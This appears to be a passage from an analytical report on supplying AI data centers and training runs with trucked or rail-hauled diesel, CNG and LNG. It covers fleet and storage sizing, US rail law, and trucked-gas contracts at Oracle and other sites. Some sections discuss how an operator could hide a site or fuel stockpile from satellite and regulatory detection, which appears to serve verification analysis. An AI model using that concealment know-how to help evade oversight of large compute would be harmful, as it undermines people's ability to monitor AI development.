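No sensible supply route takes that long to drive. In three days, even a single driver keeping to the legal limits could deliver to a site more than 800 miles away and return. Most of the trailers must therefore spend most of their time standing still, whether waiting to be filled, feeding the generators, undergoing maintenance or storing fuel at the site. If a typical round trip took one day, only 50 to 62 trailers would be in circulation, and the other 140 or so would be reserves.

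The formula therefore gives the smallest fleet that could keep up with the load, and a supplier that has promised reliable service needs several times as many trailers. At Certarus's ratio of about 1.5 trailers per megawatt, a 50 MW site would need 74 trailers, a 100 MW site 148, a 250 MW site 370 and a 500 MW site 741. These figures depend on the announcement, which describes a service that has not begun and does not give the type of trailer or the distance to the filling station. The 135 MW may also be the generators' capacity, in which case the average load would be lower and the reserve of trailers larger.

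### Unloading bays and bad weather

The same kind of formula works for the site's unloading bays:

bays in use = arrivals per hour × hours each truck occupies a bay

A 500 MW site receives about five diesel tankers an hour. If each occupies a bay for an hour, five bays will be busy on average. The operator would want perhaps eight or ten, since trucks don't arrive evenly and one may break down in a bay. Limiting deliveries to 12 hours of daylight would double the number of bays needed. The terminal or filling station needs a similar number of loading bays, unless the trucks load at several places.

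CNG needs more room because the trailers stay connected while they empty. Ten TITAN 450 trailers feeding a site at once would run out in about an hour at 500 MW, or five hours at 100 MW. The site also needs equipment to reduce the gas's pressure, and heaters to keep valves from freezing, because gas cools sharply as its pressure falls. Certarus says it will use its own high-flow pressure reduction systems for the 135 MW project.

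Kelly describes how diesel deliveries could fail at a 500 MW data center. Refilling its tanks after a 48-hour power cut would take 219 tankers. The terminal can load only a limited number of trucks an hour, hospitals and utilities may be ahead in the queue, and few trucking companies have spare trucks and drivers. Crews at the site would also have to distribute the fuel among dozens or hundreds of tanks beside the generators. During Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in 2021, late deliveries left hospitals, utilities and data centers competing for the same diesel.

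Most of these difficulties come from needing a lot of fuel at short notice. A site that runs on diesel every day would already have its trucks, drivers and place in the queue, and could pipe fuel to the generators from central tanks. Bad weather could still stop deliveries. If snow closed the roads for two days, a 100 MW site would miss 46 deliveries. If the supplier had enough spare trucks and drivers to run a quarter more trips than usual, catching up would take eight days, and a second storm in that time would make the shortage worse. The site has to cover such gaps with stored fuel.

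### Rail

A diesel tank car carries about 30,000 gallons, nearly four times as much as a road tanker. Weight again limits the load, since most American main lines accept cars of up to 286,000 pounds. One carload can generate about 392 MWh, enough to run a 100 MW site for nearly four hours.

LNG tank cars are about the same size but deliver less energy. Slides published by the National Academies give a maximum of about 30,700 gallons per car, enough to generate about 284 MWh. The figures below assume average engines, and containers the size of Alaska's.

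| Average load | Diesel tank cars per day | How long a 100-car diesel train lasts | LNG tank cars per day | LNG containers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 3 | 33 days | 4 | 18 |
| 100 MW | 6 | 16 days | 8 | 37 |
| 250 MW | 15 | 6.5 days | 21 | 92 |
| 500 MW | 31 | 3.3 days | 42 | 185 |

A unit train carries a single product from one origin to one destination. Because the railroad doesn't have to sort its cars on the way, it is usually the cheapest way to move fuel in bulk by rail. A 100-car unit train of diesel carries 3 million gallons, as much as 375 road tankers. The train is more than a mile long, so the site needs a siding or loop of that length, or enough shorter tracks to hold the train in pieces. A 50 MW site would also need room to store each trainload, which is a month's supply.

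Smaller sites could get their fuel from ordinary mixed freight trains. For a 100 MW site, a local train might bring 14 or 15 cars three times a week. A pump moving 500 gallons a minute would empty each car in an hour, so a short siding and a couple of pumps would be enough. However, cars in mixed trains spend days waiting in rail yards. If a round trip takes ten days, the fleet formula gives about 61 cars for a 100 MW site and 306 for a 500 MW one.

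A site without its own track can have fuel transferred from trains to trucks at a nearby rail terminal. A 100 MW site still receives 23 tankers a day, but each truck trip is shorter. With a two-hour round trip, two tankers working around the clock could supply a 100 MW site, and ten could supply a 500 MW site. Pumping fuel from a rail car into trucks requires hoses, space and crews at the terminal. If the fuel travels in containers, a crane can lift them from the train onto trucks without any pumping.

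CNG modules could also travel by rail, and Hexagon Agility (2026) advertises them for road, rail or sea. But a 100 MW site would need at least 41 modules a day, and putting them on a train would add a crane lift at each end. Moving them by rail makes sense only if the nearest usable pipeline is far away, and then LNG would deliver more energy in a train of the same length.

### The law on LNG by rail in the United States

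Railroads can carry diesel in ordinary tank cars, but American law restricts shipping LNG by rail. For decades, companies could ship it only in tank cars with a special permit from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal agency that regulates dangerous cargo, or in portable tanks with approval from the Federal Railroad Administration.

President Trump's first administration tried to open the railroads to LNG. In December 2019 PHMSA gave a company called Energy Transport Solutions a special permit to ship LNG in tank cars between Wyalusing, Pennsylvania, and Gibbstown, New Jersey, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Liquid Natural Gas by Rail Rule* (2025). In July 2020 the agency issued a rule that let any company ship LNG by rail without a permit in a new type of tank car with a thicker and stronger outer shell. The rule didn't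 limit the number of cars per train or set a mandatory speed limit. One company was considering trains of at least 80 cars. An 80-car train could run a 100 MW site for nine and a half days or a 500 MW site for almost two.

No trains ever carried LNG under the rule. The Biden administration proposed suspending it in 2021, and PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2023) suspended it until June 30, 2025, or until the agency finished a revised rule, whichever came first. Environmental groups, a group of states and the Puyallup Tribe, whose reservation in Washington State is next to an LNG plant, had also challenged the original rule in court.

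The challengers won in January 2025, when three D.C. Circuit judges struck down the rule allowing LNG by rail in *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Transportation* (2025). The judges found that PHMSA should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. PHMSA had argued that a serious accident was unlikely, but the judges said a low probability was not enough when a derailment could cause an explosion, a fire or a freezing cloud of flammable gas. They pointed to derailments in Kansas in 2011 and Louisiana in 2014 that tore open both the inner and outer tanks of cars of the same general class, though neither train was carrying LNG. The judges took no position on whether LNG should travel by rail.

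PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2025) then restored the pre-August 2020 wording, effective June 23, 2025. LNG again needs a special permit to travel in rail tank cars. The rules for portable tanks that meet the UN T75 standard, such as the containers used in Alaska, did not change.

The second Trump administration has shown some interest in changing the law again but has not done so. In June 2025 PHMSA asked companies whether they wanted to ship LNG in tank cars. Two months later, the administration said it had no plan for a new rule, according to Soraghan's *Could Trump put LNG trains back on track?* (2025). PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a set of LNG amendments proposed in November 2026, covers the plants that make and store LNG, not the rail cars that might carry it.

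An operator in the United States could bring in LNG by rail in containers or ask the government for a special permit. Either would alert a federal agency to the shipments. An operator trying to hide a site would do better with diesel, which delivers more energy per car and needs no such permission.

### LNG trains in practice

American railroads have carried LNG in containers only on a small scale. In 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration allowed the Alaska Railroad to run at most two LNG trains a week, with eight tanks each, Progressive Railroading reported. Sixteen tanks a week could support an average load of only about 6 MW. The railroad also had to inspect its track more often, train its crews and local emergency services, and send the agency a monthly count of the tanks it moved. In Florida, a railroad was carrying LNG containers between Hialeah, near Miami, and Port Everglades,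 according to the federal Office of Technical Oversight (2019).

Japan has regularly shipped LNG by rail on the northern island of Hokkaido since 2000, according to slides from the National Academies. The commercial route runs about 170 miles from Tomakomai to Kushiro, and each train carries up to 40 containers. If those are as large as Alaska's, one train could run a 100 MW site for about 26 hours, and a 500 MW site would need between four and five trains a day. In 2021, Germany tested a longer route, sending LNG for power generation about 500 miles from Brunsbüttel on the North Sea coast to Ingolstadt in Bavaria. Japan's shipments show that a daily container train is feasible, but none of these routes comes close to supplying 500 MW.

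### Where each mode becomes impractical

As sites get larger, CNG becomes impractical before the other fuels do. A 50 or 100 MW site needs 20 to 46 trailers a day, and Certarus has committed to supplying 135 MW. A 250 MW site would need more than 100 deliveries a day and, at Certarus's ratio, a fleet of 370 trailers. A 500 MW site would need a delivery every six or seven minutes and a fleet of about 740 trailers, equivalent to a third of the roughly 2,250 modules Hexagon Agility has in operation worldwide. Certarus placed Hexagon Agility's largest order yet in July 2026, worth about $100 million, and most of it won't be delivered until the second half of 2027. A supplier might manage 250 MW with a year or two to prepare, but 500 MW of continuous supply is impractical at present.

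The planned pipeline for Project Jupiter, a still larger load, could deliver 400,000 dekatherms (400,000 MMBtu) a day, according to the energy news site Inspenet. Replacing it at full capacity would take about 760 to 860 CNG trailers a day, or at least one every two minutes. Trucks could supply only the first part of a campus that size.

LNG trailers carry more, and a well-designed site could handle the 130 arrivals a day needed at 500 MW. Producing enough LNG is harder, because many American plants that fill road trailers make around 100,000 gallons a day. A 100 MW site would use the entire output of two or three such plants, and a 500 MW site would need thirteen. LNG by road is therefore practical at 50 MW, demanding at 100 MW and unlikely at 250 MW or more, unless the site is near an export terminal that can load trucks or the operator builds its own liquefaction plant.

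Diesel tankers can work across the whole range. A 500 MW site would need 115 a day, which is a large but ordinary haulage job when done routinely, if the terminals are within about 100 miles and can spare the fuel. Kelly considers refueling a site of that size by truck nearly impossible, but he is describing an emergency. Even routine deliveries would have little margin for error, since a single closed road would hold up five trucks an hour. From about 250 MW upward, rail is the better choice for anyone who can build a siding. A 500 MW site would then need two 100-car trains a week, and occasionally a third, instead of about 800 tankers.

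## Fuel storage at the site

A site with no pipeline needs to store fuel. At 100 MW, it burns about one tanker load of diesel an hour, so without stored fuel a single late truck would stop the computing. Customers on a gas pipeline depend less on storage because the compressed gas in the pipe serves as a reserve. The pipeline company Williams has signed a 13-year contract to replace a data center's diesel backup with pipeline capacity. Its chief operating officer, Larry Larsen, said people had assumed that replacing diesel backup required CNG or LNG stored on site (DiChristopher and Staines 2026).

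### Days of autonomy

Engineers describe a fuel reserve by its days of autonomy, which is how long the site could run at full load with no deliveries:

stored fuel = daily fuel use × days of autonomy

The operator decides how many days of fuel to store by estimating how long deliveries might stop. Two days would cover most snowstorms and road closures. Seven would cover a severe storm and the queues at the fuel terminal afterwards, and thirty might cover a refinery shutdown or a long strike. A large reserve also gives some protection against price shocks, since an operator with a month's fuel could briefly put off buying more. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported that conflict in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the US and up to 80% elsewhere.

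The table assumes average engines. A barrel is 42 gallons, and the CNG column counts full TITAN 510 trailers.

| Load and days of autonomy | Diesel (gallons) | Diesel (barrels) | LNG (gallons) | CNG trailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, 2 days | 367,000 | 8,700 | 518,000 | 81 |
| 100 MW, 7 days | 1.29 million | 30,600 | 1.81 million | 284 |
| 100 MW, 30 days | 5.51 million | 131,000 | 7.77 million | 1,220 |
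| 500 MW, 2 days | 1.84 million | 43,700 | 2.59 million | 405 |
| 500 MW, 7 days | 6.43 million | 153,000 | 9.07 million | 1,420 |
| 500 MW, 30 days | 27.5 million | 656,000 | 38.9 million | 6,080 |

A site that receives fuel by rail may need more storage than these figures suggest. A 100-car train brings 3 million gallons of diesel, and the tanks must hold all of it plus whatever fuel remains when the train arrives. A 100 MW site that always keeps at least seven days' supply would need room for about 4.3 million gallons.

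After an interruption, the operator also has to rebuild the reserve while the generators keep burning fuel. Refilling an empty seven-day store takes four weeks with a quarter more trips than usual, so a cautious operator would store more than the longest single interruption requires.

Most ordinary data centers store about 48 hours' worth of diesel for power cuts, according to Kelly, which comes to 1.75 million gallons at 500 MW. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. A two-day reserve at an off-pipeline site would therefore be no larger than normal backup. But backup diesel may sit for months, while an off-pipeline site empties and refills its tanks continuously.

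An off-pipeline site would probably keep nearly all its fuel in large central tanks. Many backup generators, by contrast, stand on top of their own fuel tanks, which typically hold enough for only 12 to 24 hours, according to Kelly in *The Diesel Dilemma Series*. Larger tanks elsewhere on the site hold the rest.

### Diesel tanks

Diesel can be stored in a plain steel cylinder. *UFC 3-460-01* (2019), the US military's design criteria for fuel facilities, is a useful guide to the number and spacing of tanks. It calls for at least two tanks for each fuel, so that crews can test a new delivery in one while the site draws on the other. The standard designs for large upright tanks range from 5,000 to 100,000 barrels, and anything larger needs special approval. Large upright tanks must stand at least one diameter apart, and diesel tanks of more than 50,000 gallons must be at least 100 feet from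 buildings and the property line.

The next table applies those rules to tanks with fuel 40 feet deep. It leaves 100 feet clear on every side.

| Load and days of autonomy | Number of tanks | Diameter of each | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, 2 days | 2 | 28 feet | 1.5 acres |
| 100 MW, 7 days | 2 | 52 feet | 2.1 acres |
| 100 MW, 30 days | 2 | 108 feet | 3.7 acres |
| 500 MW, 2 days | 2 | 63 feet | 2.3 acres |
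| 500 MW, 7 days | 2 | 117 feet | 4 acres |
| 500 MW, 30 days | 7 | 129 feet | 15 acres |

Real tanks would be slightly larger, since pumps can't draw out the last of the fuel and crews leave some space at the top.

The land includes room for dikes, which are walls that contain the fuel if a tank leaks. The basin they form normally has to hold the contents of its largest tank. An older military manual, *UFC 3-460-03* (2003), adds an allowance for heavy rain or one foot of extra height, whichever is greater. It describes the standard Air Force dike as an earth bank with at least three inches of reinforced concrete on its top and slopes. If each tank stands in a square basin twice as wide as the tank, the walls need to be about nine feet high. Tanks could share a larger basin with lower walls.

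Even a week's diesel for a 500 MW data center needs only about four acres, which would matter little at a remote site. Kelly complains that a tank farm for a data center of that size takes up valuable land. That may be true in Northern Virginia, where data centers compete for industrial sites.

### LNG tanks

LNG storage tanks need the same kind of insulation as LNG road trailers. Factory-built tanks hold little compared with what a data center burns. Clean Energy's *LNG Storage and Regasification* (2026) lists tanks of 4,000 to 40,000 gallons. A 100 MW site would need 13 of the largest to store two days' fuel and 46 to store seven days' fuel. Clean Energy's *LNG Equipment* describes an upright tank 11 feet wide and 39 feet tall. Judging by the weight of its contents, it holds about 16,000 gallons, enough to run a 100 MW site for an hour and a half.

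Larger loads need larger tanks. The engineering company Linde makes horizontal "bullet" tanks of up to 1,000 cubic meters and spheres of up to 8,000 cubic meters, according to TankTerminals' *LNG Infrastructure Growth Spurs New Storage Solutions*. The largest sphere would be about 81 feet across and hold 2.1 million gallons, about eight days' supply for 100 MW. A 500 MW site would need five of these spheres to store seven days of fuel and 19 to store thirty days. For thirty days, a single flat-bottomed tank like those at export terminals would probably make more sense.

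The site also needs vaporizers to turn the LNG back into gas. Ambient vaporizers, which Clean Energy supplies, are racks of finned tubes that take heat from the air. Vaporizing enough LNG for a 100 MW load takes roughly 4 to 5 MW of heat. The generators give off well over 100 MW of waste heat, so the operator could use some of that instead of heat from the air.

Safety distances largely determine how much land LNG storage takes. Spilled LNG boils into a cold, flammable cloud that can drift some distance before it ignites. American safety distances for LNG plants are therefore based on how far the gas and the heat of a fire could reach, which depends on the tank, the basin around it and the weather. An 81-foot sphere takes a little under two acres with 100 feet clear on every side, and nearly eleven acres with 300 feet clear.

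### CNG trailers

Suppliers rarely store CNG in large fixed tanks. High pressure requires strong, expensive cylinders, which the delivery trailers already have, so the reserve is usually a row of full trailers. About 40 trailers fit on an acre with room for tractors to turn. Seven days' supply would fill 284 trailers and about seven acres for 100 MW, or 1,420 trailers and about 34 acres for 500 MW, not counting any gaps for fire safety.

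There may not be enough trailers to hold a reserve at the site. A seven-day reserve at 500 MW would use nearly two-thirds of the modules that Hexagon Agility has in operation worldwide, and a thirty-day reserve would need almost three times the company's total.

Reserves in practice will probably be much smaller. If all of the roughly 140 spare trailers in Certarus's planned fleet were full and parked at its 135 MW customer's site, they would hold enough fuel for two to three days. Some will be empty or under repair, so the actual reserve is likely to be lower.

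### Stockpiling before a training run

An operator could also stockpile fuel before starting to train. A 100-day run at 100 MW with new engines needs about 400,000 barrels of diesel, or 2,090 tanker loads. Delivering the fuel as the engines burn it would take 21 trucks a day. Delivering it beforehand would take about six trucks a day over one year, or three a day over two years. Storing it all would require a tank farm of about ten acres, with five tanks each around 120 feet across.

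If deliveries continued during the run, the tanks could be slightly smaller. Delivering the same fuel over two years and 100 days would take two or three trucks a day, and the stock would peak at about 350,000 barrels. But stockpiling can't reduce long-term traffic to a data center that runs all year, because deliveries have to match consumption.

Remote mines already keep stocks this large. The Diavik diamond mine in northern Canada had no grid connection and no year-round road, so it brought in its diesel over an ice road open for about eight weeks each winter. Diavik (2014) puts the mine's storage capacity at 80 million liters, or about 500,000 barrels. The earlier *Diavik Diamond Mine Fact Book* lists six tanks of 18 million liters each, which would total about 680,000 barrels. Either amount would be enough for the 100-day run.

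Diavik used far less than 100 MW of electricity. When the fact book came out, the mine normally ran three 4.4 MW diesel generators and was expanding its power plant. It needed so much storage because it went about ten months between deliveries and the same tanks supplied its vehicles and heating. In 2012, the winter road brought 3,160 loads of fuel, cement, explosives and other supplies to the mine in 57 days, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Another “safe” winter road season for Diavik Mines* (2012). That is an average of 55 loads a day. Even a year's storage did not remove every risk. In 2006, a mild winter cut the road season short, and the company had to fly in equipment.

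An operator willing to wait two years could more simply train slowly. Spread over two years, the 100-day run becomes an average load of less than 14 MW, which also needs about three diesel tankers a day. Training slowly needs no tank farm and only about a seventh as many chips. It also finishes 100 days earlier than stockpiling, which takes two years to fill the tanks before the run starts.

Stockpiling makes more sense if the chips are not yet available, since later chips will do more computing with the same fuel. It also limits the generators' heat and noise to 100 days, but the operator has to hide a large, idle tank farm for two years.

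### How long the fuel keeps

Diesel slowly deteriorates in storage. It reacts with oxygen, and water that collects in the tank allows microbes to grow and clog filters. To remove water, the military criteria require a tank floor that slopes to a low point. By a common rule of thumb, untreated diesel lasts six months to a year, but additives and regular filtering can keep it usable for longer. *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, by the fuel distributor Mansfield Energy, lists a long shelf life among diesel's advantages. Diavik's yearly deliveries show that a large site can rely on diesel many months old. A one- or two-year stockpile would need extra testing and filtering, but aging would probably not make the plan unworkable.

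LNG is much harder to store because heat leaking through the insulation slowly turns the liquid into gas, which engineers call boil-off. The operator has to burn this gas, chill it back into a liquid or vent it before the pressure gets too high. Clean Energy rates its upright tank at a loss of 0.12% a day.

This hardly matters while the generators are running, because at that rate a full seven-day store loses less than 1% of a day's fuel each day, and the engines can burn the gas. A full 100-day store for a 100 MW run would be a bigger problem, giving off the equivalent of 31,000 gallons of LNG a day, enough to generate about 12 MW. If the site didn't use the gas, the store would lose around 40% of its contents in a year. Bigger tanks lose a smaller share because they have less surface area per gallon, and refrigeration can turn the gas back into liquid. Even with both, the operator would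 have to maintain a large refrigerated plant for a year or more before the run began.

CNG doesn't boil off, but a 100-day supply for 100 MW would fill more than 4,000 trailers. Diesel is therefore the only practical fuel for a large stockpile.

### What satellites can read from tanks

Satellite companies estimate how much oil a country has stored by looking at tanks with floating roofs. The roof rests on the oil and sinks as the tank empties, so the wall casts a wider shadow on it. An analyst can work out the depth of the roof from the width of the shadow and the position of the sun.

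The shadow may be only a few pixels wide, which makes this difficult. Kaleem, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Points, Not Pixels*, trained a model to find the shadow's edges. On computer-generated images, its average error was about 1.3% of the tank's height. On 6,558 images of tanks from real aerial photographs, only about half of its estimates passed checks for internal consistency. The photographs had no record of how full the tanks were, so the accuracy of these estimates is unknown.

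Radar satellites can make similar measurements at night and through clouds. Villamil Lopez and Stilla (2021), in *Monitoring of Oil Tank Filling with Spaceborne SAR using Coherent Scatterers*, tested a method on images of 167 tanks in the port of Rotterdam. The method can estimate a tank's capacity and identify whether its roof is fixed or floating, but it can estimate the fuel level only if the roof floats. The radar satellite company ICEYE says this limit applies to remote sensing in general, because the sensors can't see through a roof.

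Most diesel tanks have fixed roofs. Floating roofs reduce evaporation, which matters most for volatile liquids such as crude oil and gasoline. Fixed roofs are best suited to less volatile products such as distillates, which include diesel, according to AmSpec (2011). Chemical Engineering's *Designing atmospheric storage tanks* explains that floating roofs are mostly for liquids with a flash point below 37.8 °C. The flash point is the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite, and for ordinary diesel it is above 50 °C. Some military diesel tanks have a floating cover under a fixed roof, where it can't be seen from above.

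Analysts can still see and measure the tanks. *Remotely sensed above-ground storage tank dataset for object detection and infrastructure assessment* (Robinson, Bradbury and Borsuk, 2024) maps more than 130,000 tanks of various kinds across the United States, including ones with closed roofs, and records their diameters. In principle, analysts could therefore find a new tank farm easily, but they would also find a great many with ordinary uses. The tank farm's size would also be a poor guide to the site's power use, because two tanks holding a total of 30,600 barrels could supply 100 MW for a week or 500 MW for less than a day and a half.

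Thermal cameras may eventually reveal the level in fixed-roof tanks. Liquid warms and cools more slowly than the air space above it, so the tank wall can show a temperature difference at the fuel's surface. According to *IR imaging for checking tank levels*, this works best on uninsulated, single-walled tanks whose level changes slowly. A diesel stockpile would meet these conditions unless the operator insulated the tanks.

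The company SatVu wants to measure tank levels from orbit using thermal images. *Oil Facilities Monitoring with High-Resolution Thermal Satellite Data* (Kozyr, 2024) includes images from its first satellite in which fixed-roof tanks had different heat patterns. Kozyr, who works for SatVu, attributed these to different amounts of oil but gave no measure of accuracy. The camera's resolution was 3.5 meters at best, so a 40-foot tank wall would be only three or four pixels high even in a side view. That satellite failed after six months. Its successor is now returning images of energy sites, but SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) does not mention tank levels.

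Radar might also detect the slight change in a tank's shape as it fills. In *On The Potential of InSAR for Estimating Crude Oil Volume Changes*, Akiki, de Franchis and colleagues found a correlation between radar signals from fixed points on tanks and how full the tanks were. They tested floating-roof tanks because the roofs gave them a known level to compare with. The method might also work on fixed-roof tanks, but that needs further research.

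LNG is no easier to measure. Fortune (2017) reported that the satellite analysis company Orbital Insight regarded natural gas as invisible from the air. LNG tanks are also heavily insulated, which would hide most of the temperature difference a thermal camera needs.

National oil estimates would be little help in spotting a stockpile. Fortune reported that two companies, at about the same time, estimated China's crude stocks at 827 million and 639 million barrels. The difference between the two estimates was 470 times the diesel needed to supply 100 MW for 100 days. An investigator would have to study individual tanks, and would need a reason to pick those tanks.

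Burying a tank can hide its capacity as well as its fuel level. The US military has standard designs for steel-lined concrete tanks that hold 10,000 to 100,000 barrels and are buried or covered with earth, but these tanks are uncommon at its bases in the continental United States. *Liquid Storage Requirements*, an Air Force document, normally limits underground storage to small operating tanks, essential overseas bases and war reserves. A government could bury enough diesel for a long training run, but satellites might detect the excavation, and trucks or trains would still have to fill the tanks.

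## Places that already run large loads on hauled fuel

Several American AI data centers have used natural gas delivered by truck. Their operators buy it as a temporary supply until a pipeline or another permanent connection is ready. The largest supply known to have started serves a 60 MW site near Salt Lake City, and larger ones are due to begin in 2027.

Most public information about these sites comes from press reports and from fuel suppliers, who announce contracts to attract investors. No operator has published metered fuel use, so the loads below are the amounts that suppliers have agreed to support, and the daily delivery counts are estimates that assume average engines and the payloads used earlier.

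### Oracle's trucked gas

Oracle builds data centers and rents their computing power to OpenAI and other customers. On October 8, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was using trucked CNG at sites where pipelines were late. Stan's summary of the report for The Next Web lists two sites that had used trucked CNG and a third where Oracle was considering it.

At the first site, outside Salt Lake City, Certarus trucked in gas for more than a year while a pipeline was pending. *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电*, 鲍's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, attributes Bloomberg's account to people familiar with the project. Neither 鲍's summary nor Stan's gives the site's load, and it is unclear how much computing the site did in that time. Stan writes that the deliveries kept the site "running" and also "moving", so the gas may have powered working servers, construction and testing, or some of each.

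The second site is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where VoltaGrid, a Texas power company, supplies trucked gas to power early work. Oracle didn't answer Bloomberg's request for comment, but it soon afterwards thanked VoltaGrid on social media for helping it deliver computing to customers on time.

The load at Shackelford County is also unknown, but it must be a small part of what the finished campus will need. Ten of the campus's 4.25 MW engines at full load would use 17 to 20 trailers of CNG a day, while the whole campus would use 740 to 840 at the average load of about 1,820 MW estimated earlier.

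Power Magazine reports that Oracle has arranged about 1,000 MW of on-site gas generation for a West Texas campus with the developer Vantage, because connecting to the state's grid would take an estimated five to seven years. On-site generation avoids that wait, but the site still needs fuel, and the gas pipeline can also be delayed.

The third site is Project Jupiter in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where the only problem is a late pipeline. Oracle plans to install up to 2,450 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells there. The gas is supposed to come from El Paso through a pipeline less than 18 miles long, initially estimated to cost $60 million. The federal Bureau of Land Management used emergency powers to cut the pipeline's environmental review from a year to 14 days, according to Sierra County Citizen's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center*.

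The pipeline was also supposed to cross state land, but New Mexico's commissioner of public lands, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission, and did so again in July 2026 (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). The pipeline company had to plan a new route. It had meant to open the line in the summer of 2026, but by August its federal filings listed early 2027 as the earliest possible date, according to KANW (2026), a public radio station in Albuquerque.

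Trucks would let Oracle start the first part of the campus before the pipeline opens. SemiAnalysis estimates that supplying 100 MW, or 4% of the planned capacity, would take one large trailer every 40 minutes. Oracle was still considering trucks on October 10, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). It had already sent the project's developer a force majeure notice, which could excuse Oracle from some payments if events outside its control cause further delay.

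### Certarus's 50 and 60 MW contracts

Certarus, which supplied Oracle's Utah site, had been announcing data center contracts for a year before Bloomberg's report. In September 2025 it said it would supply CNG for about 50 MW of generation at a site in the United States. It described the customer only as a "major hyperscale data center operator", meaning one of the companies that run the largest data centers. Certarus was to deliver gas day and night, from the first equipment tests to full-power operation, until a pipeline was ready. It said it was already moving equipment to the site. At full load, the generators would use 20 to 23 trailers of CNG a day, or about 7,400 to 8,400 a year.

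In May 2026 Certarus announced a second large contract, to be the main gas supplier for a 60 MW data center near Salt Lake City. It again didn't name the customer. Deliveries were to start that month and continue through testing and early operations, until permanent infrastructure was in place. A 60 MW load needs 24 to 28 trailers a day.

To fill them, Certarus opened a hub southeast of the city, where it compresses gas from a pipeline. Dale Winger, the company's president, said the data center gave the hub enough steady business to get started and that he expected to add other customers, according to MarketBeat's *Superior Plus Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). A few months later Superior Plus (2026), which owns Certarus, told investors that the Utah hub had opened in May and was already becoming one of its busiest. This is good evidence that large deliveries began, although the hub may also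 serve other customers.

Winger also said that the gas supply to Certarus's first data center customer had been completely reliable, though the record covers less than a year. He was speaking to investors and had good reason to present the service well, but an outage at a large data center would have been hard to hide from the customer.

The same parent company has had more trouble delivering propane. In the cold winter of 2025–26, its customers' tanks fell below normal levels, and it had to make emergency deliveries while reorganizing its routes. A single data center with a dedicated fleet is easier to serve than many small propane customers, but bad weather can still strain an experienced fuel hauler.

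Customers often use trucked gas for longer than they first intended. Superior Plus said that several of its early data center projects had continued past their original end dates. The contract values suggest that the original terms were short. By May 2026 the company had signed six data center contracts worth more than $350 million, of which more than $300 million was for the 135 MW project due to start in 2027. At the same annual price per megawatt, the other $50 million would buy about 56 MW for a year, or only about six months of supply for the 50 and 60 MW sites together. This estimate is rough because both totals are minimums and prices may differ between contracts.

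The rest of Certarus's data center work appears to be much smaller. A contract signed in the second quarter of 2026 was for less than a year and needed only a few trailers, which Winger said was typical of the awards so far. At the 135 MW project's ratio of trailers to megawatts, a few trailers would support a few megawatts. Some customers also use trucked gas to supplement another supply at data centers that are already running, so not every contract is for a site that runs on trucked gas alone.

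### Which contract supplied Oracle

No public statement connects Oracle's Utah site with either of these contracts. The 60 MW contract is for the right area, but its deliveries began in May 2026. By then, according to Bloomberg, trucks had been supplying Oracle's site for at least seven months.

The 50 MW contract fits the dates better. Winger said Certarus won its first data center work in the third quarter of 2025, and the 50 MW contract, announced that September, appears to be that work. If Certarus supplied the Oracle site from the beginning, deliveries must have started between July and early October 2025. However, Certarus has never said which state the 50 MW site is in, and it had no hub in Utah at the time.

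Both contracts could also be for the same campus, with the second starting as more buildings opened, or the 60 MW site could belong to another company. So it would be a mistake to add the two loads and attribute the total to Oracle.

### Stabilis's LNG contracts

Trucked LNG for AI data centers is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 Stabilis Solutions (2026), a small LNG producer in Houston, announced a contract worth about $200 million to supply a US data center. Deliveries should begin in the first quarter of 2027 and continue for two years. Stabilis named neither the data center nor the buyer, a company that provides temporary power plants. Stabilis has since won a contract for a second data center, according to LNG Prime's *Stabilis bags new LNG supply contract*.

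Stabilis didn't announce the first data center's load either, but its earlier sales allow a rough estimate. In 2023 it delivered enough LNG to generate about 236,000 MWh, and those sales made up 25% of its revenue, according to COMPRESSORtech2's *Stabilis Solutions extends LNG agreement*. Its annual revenue has never reached $100 million, so the buyers paid less than $25 million, or less than $106 per MWh. The new contract is worth about $100 million a year, which at 2023 prices would buy at least 944,000 MWh, an average load of about 108 MW.

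Prices may well be higher in 2027. If they are 50% higher, the same money would buy fuel for about 72 MW. The contract is also take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less, and the actual load could be lower still. A reasonable guess is 70 to 110 MW, which would need about 19 to 28 LNG trailers a day.

The source of all that LNG is unclear. A 100 MW load would use the whole output of two or three typical American plants that fill road trailers. Stabilis is planning a plant in Galveston, Texas, that would produce 350,000 gallons a day, but by February 2026 it had committed 56% of the output to other customers. The company doesn't expect the plant to open until the end of 2027, most of a year after deliveries to the data center begin. Stabilis will have to use other plants at first, and perhaps buy from other producers.

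Casey Crenshaw, Stabilis's executive chairman, said data centers typically want LNG for three to nine months while testing a new site, because operators start up one block of equipment at a time as they wait for a pipeline or power line. Bridge supply, which powers a working data center until it gets a permanent connection, usually lasts two to five years, MarketBeat reported. If he is right, commercial sites will soon have run on trucked fuel for as long as some of the training runs considered earlier. But Crenshaw sells LNG, and Stabilis had not yet begun supplying its first data center when he gave these figures.

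### How the deliveries became public

The suppliers made the first disclosures and chose what went in them. Certarus's parent company is listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange, and Stabilis is listed on Nasdaq. Both suppliers wanted investors to know they had found a large new market. Their customers had less reason to want publicity, and the announcements did not name them.

Bloomberg named Oracle more than a year after trucks began supplying the Utah site. News of the trucking plan for Project Jupiter also went from Bloomberg to the local press. Gentin covers the project for Searchlight New Mexico, a local newsroom, and her article credits Bloomberg with reporting the plan.

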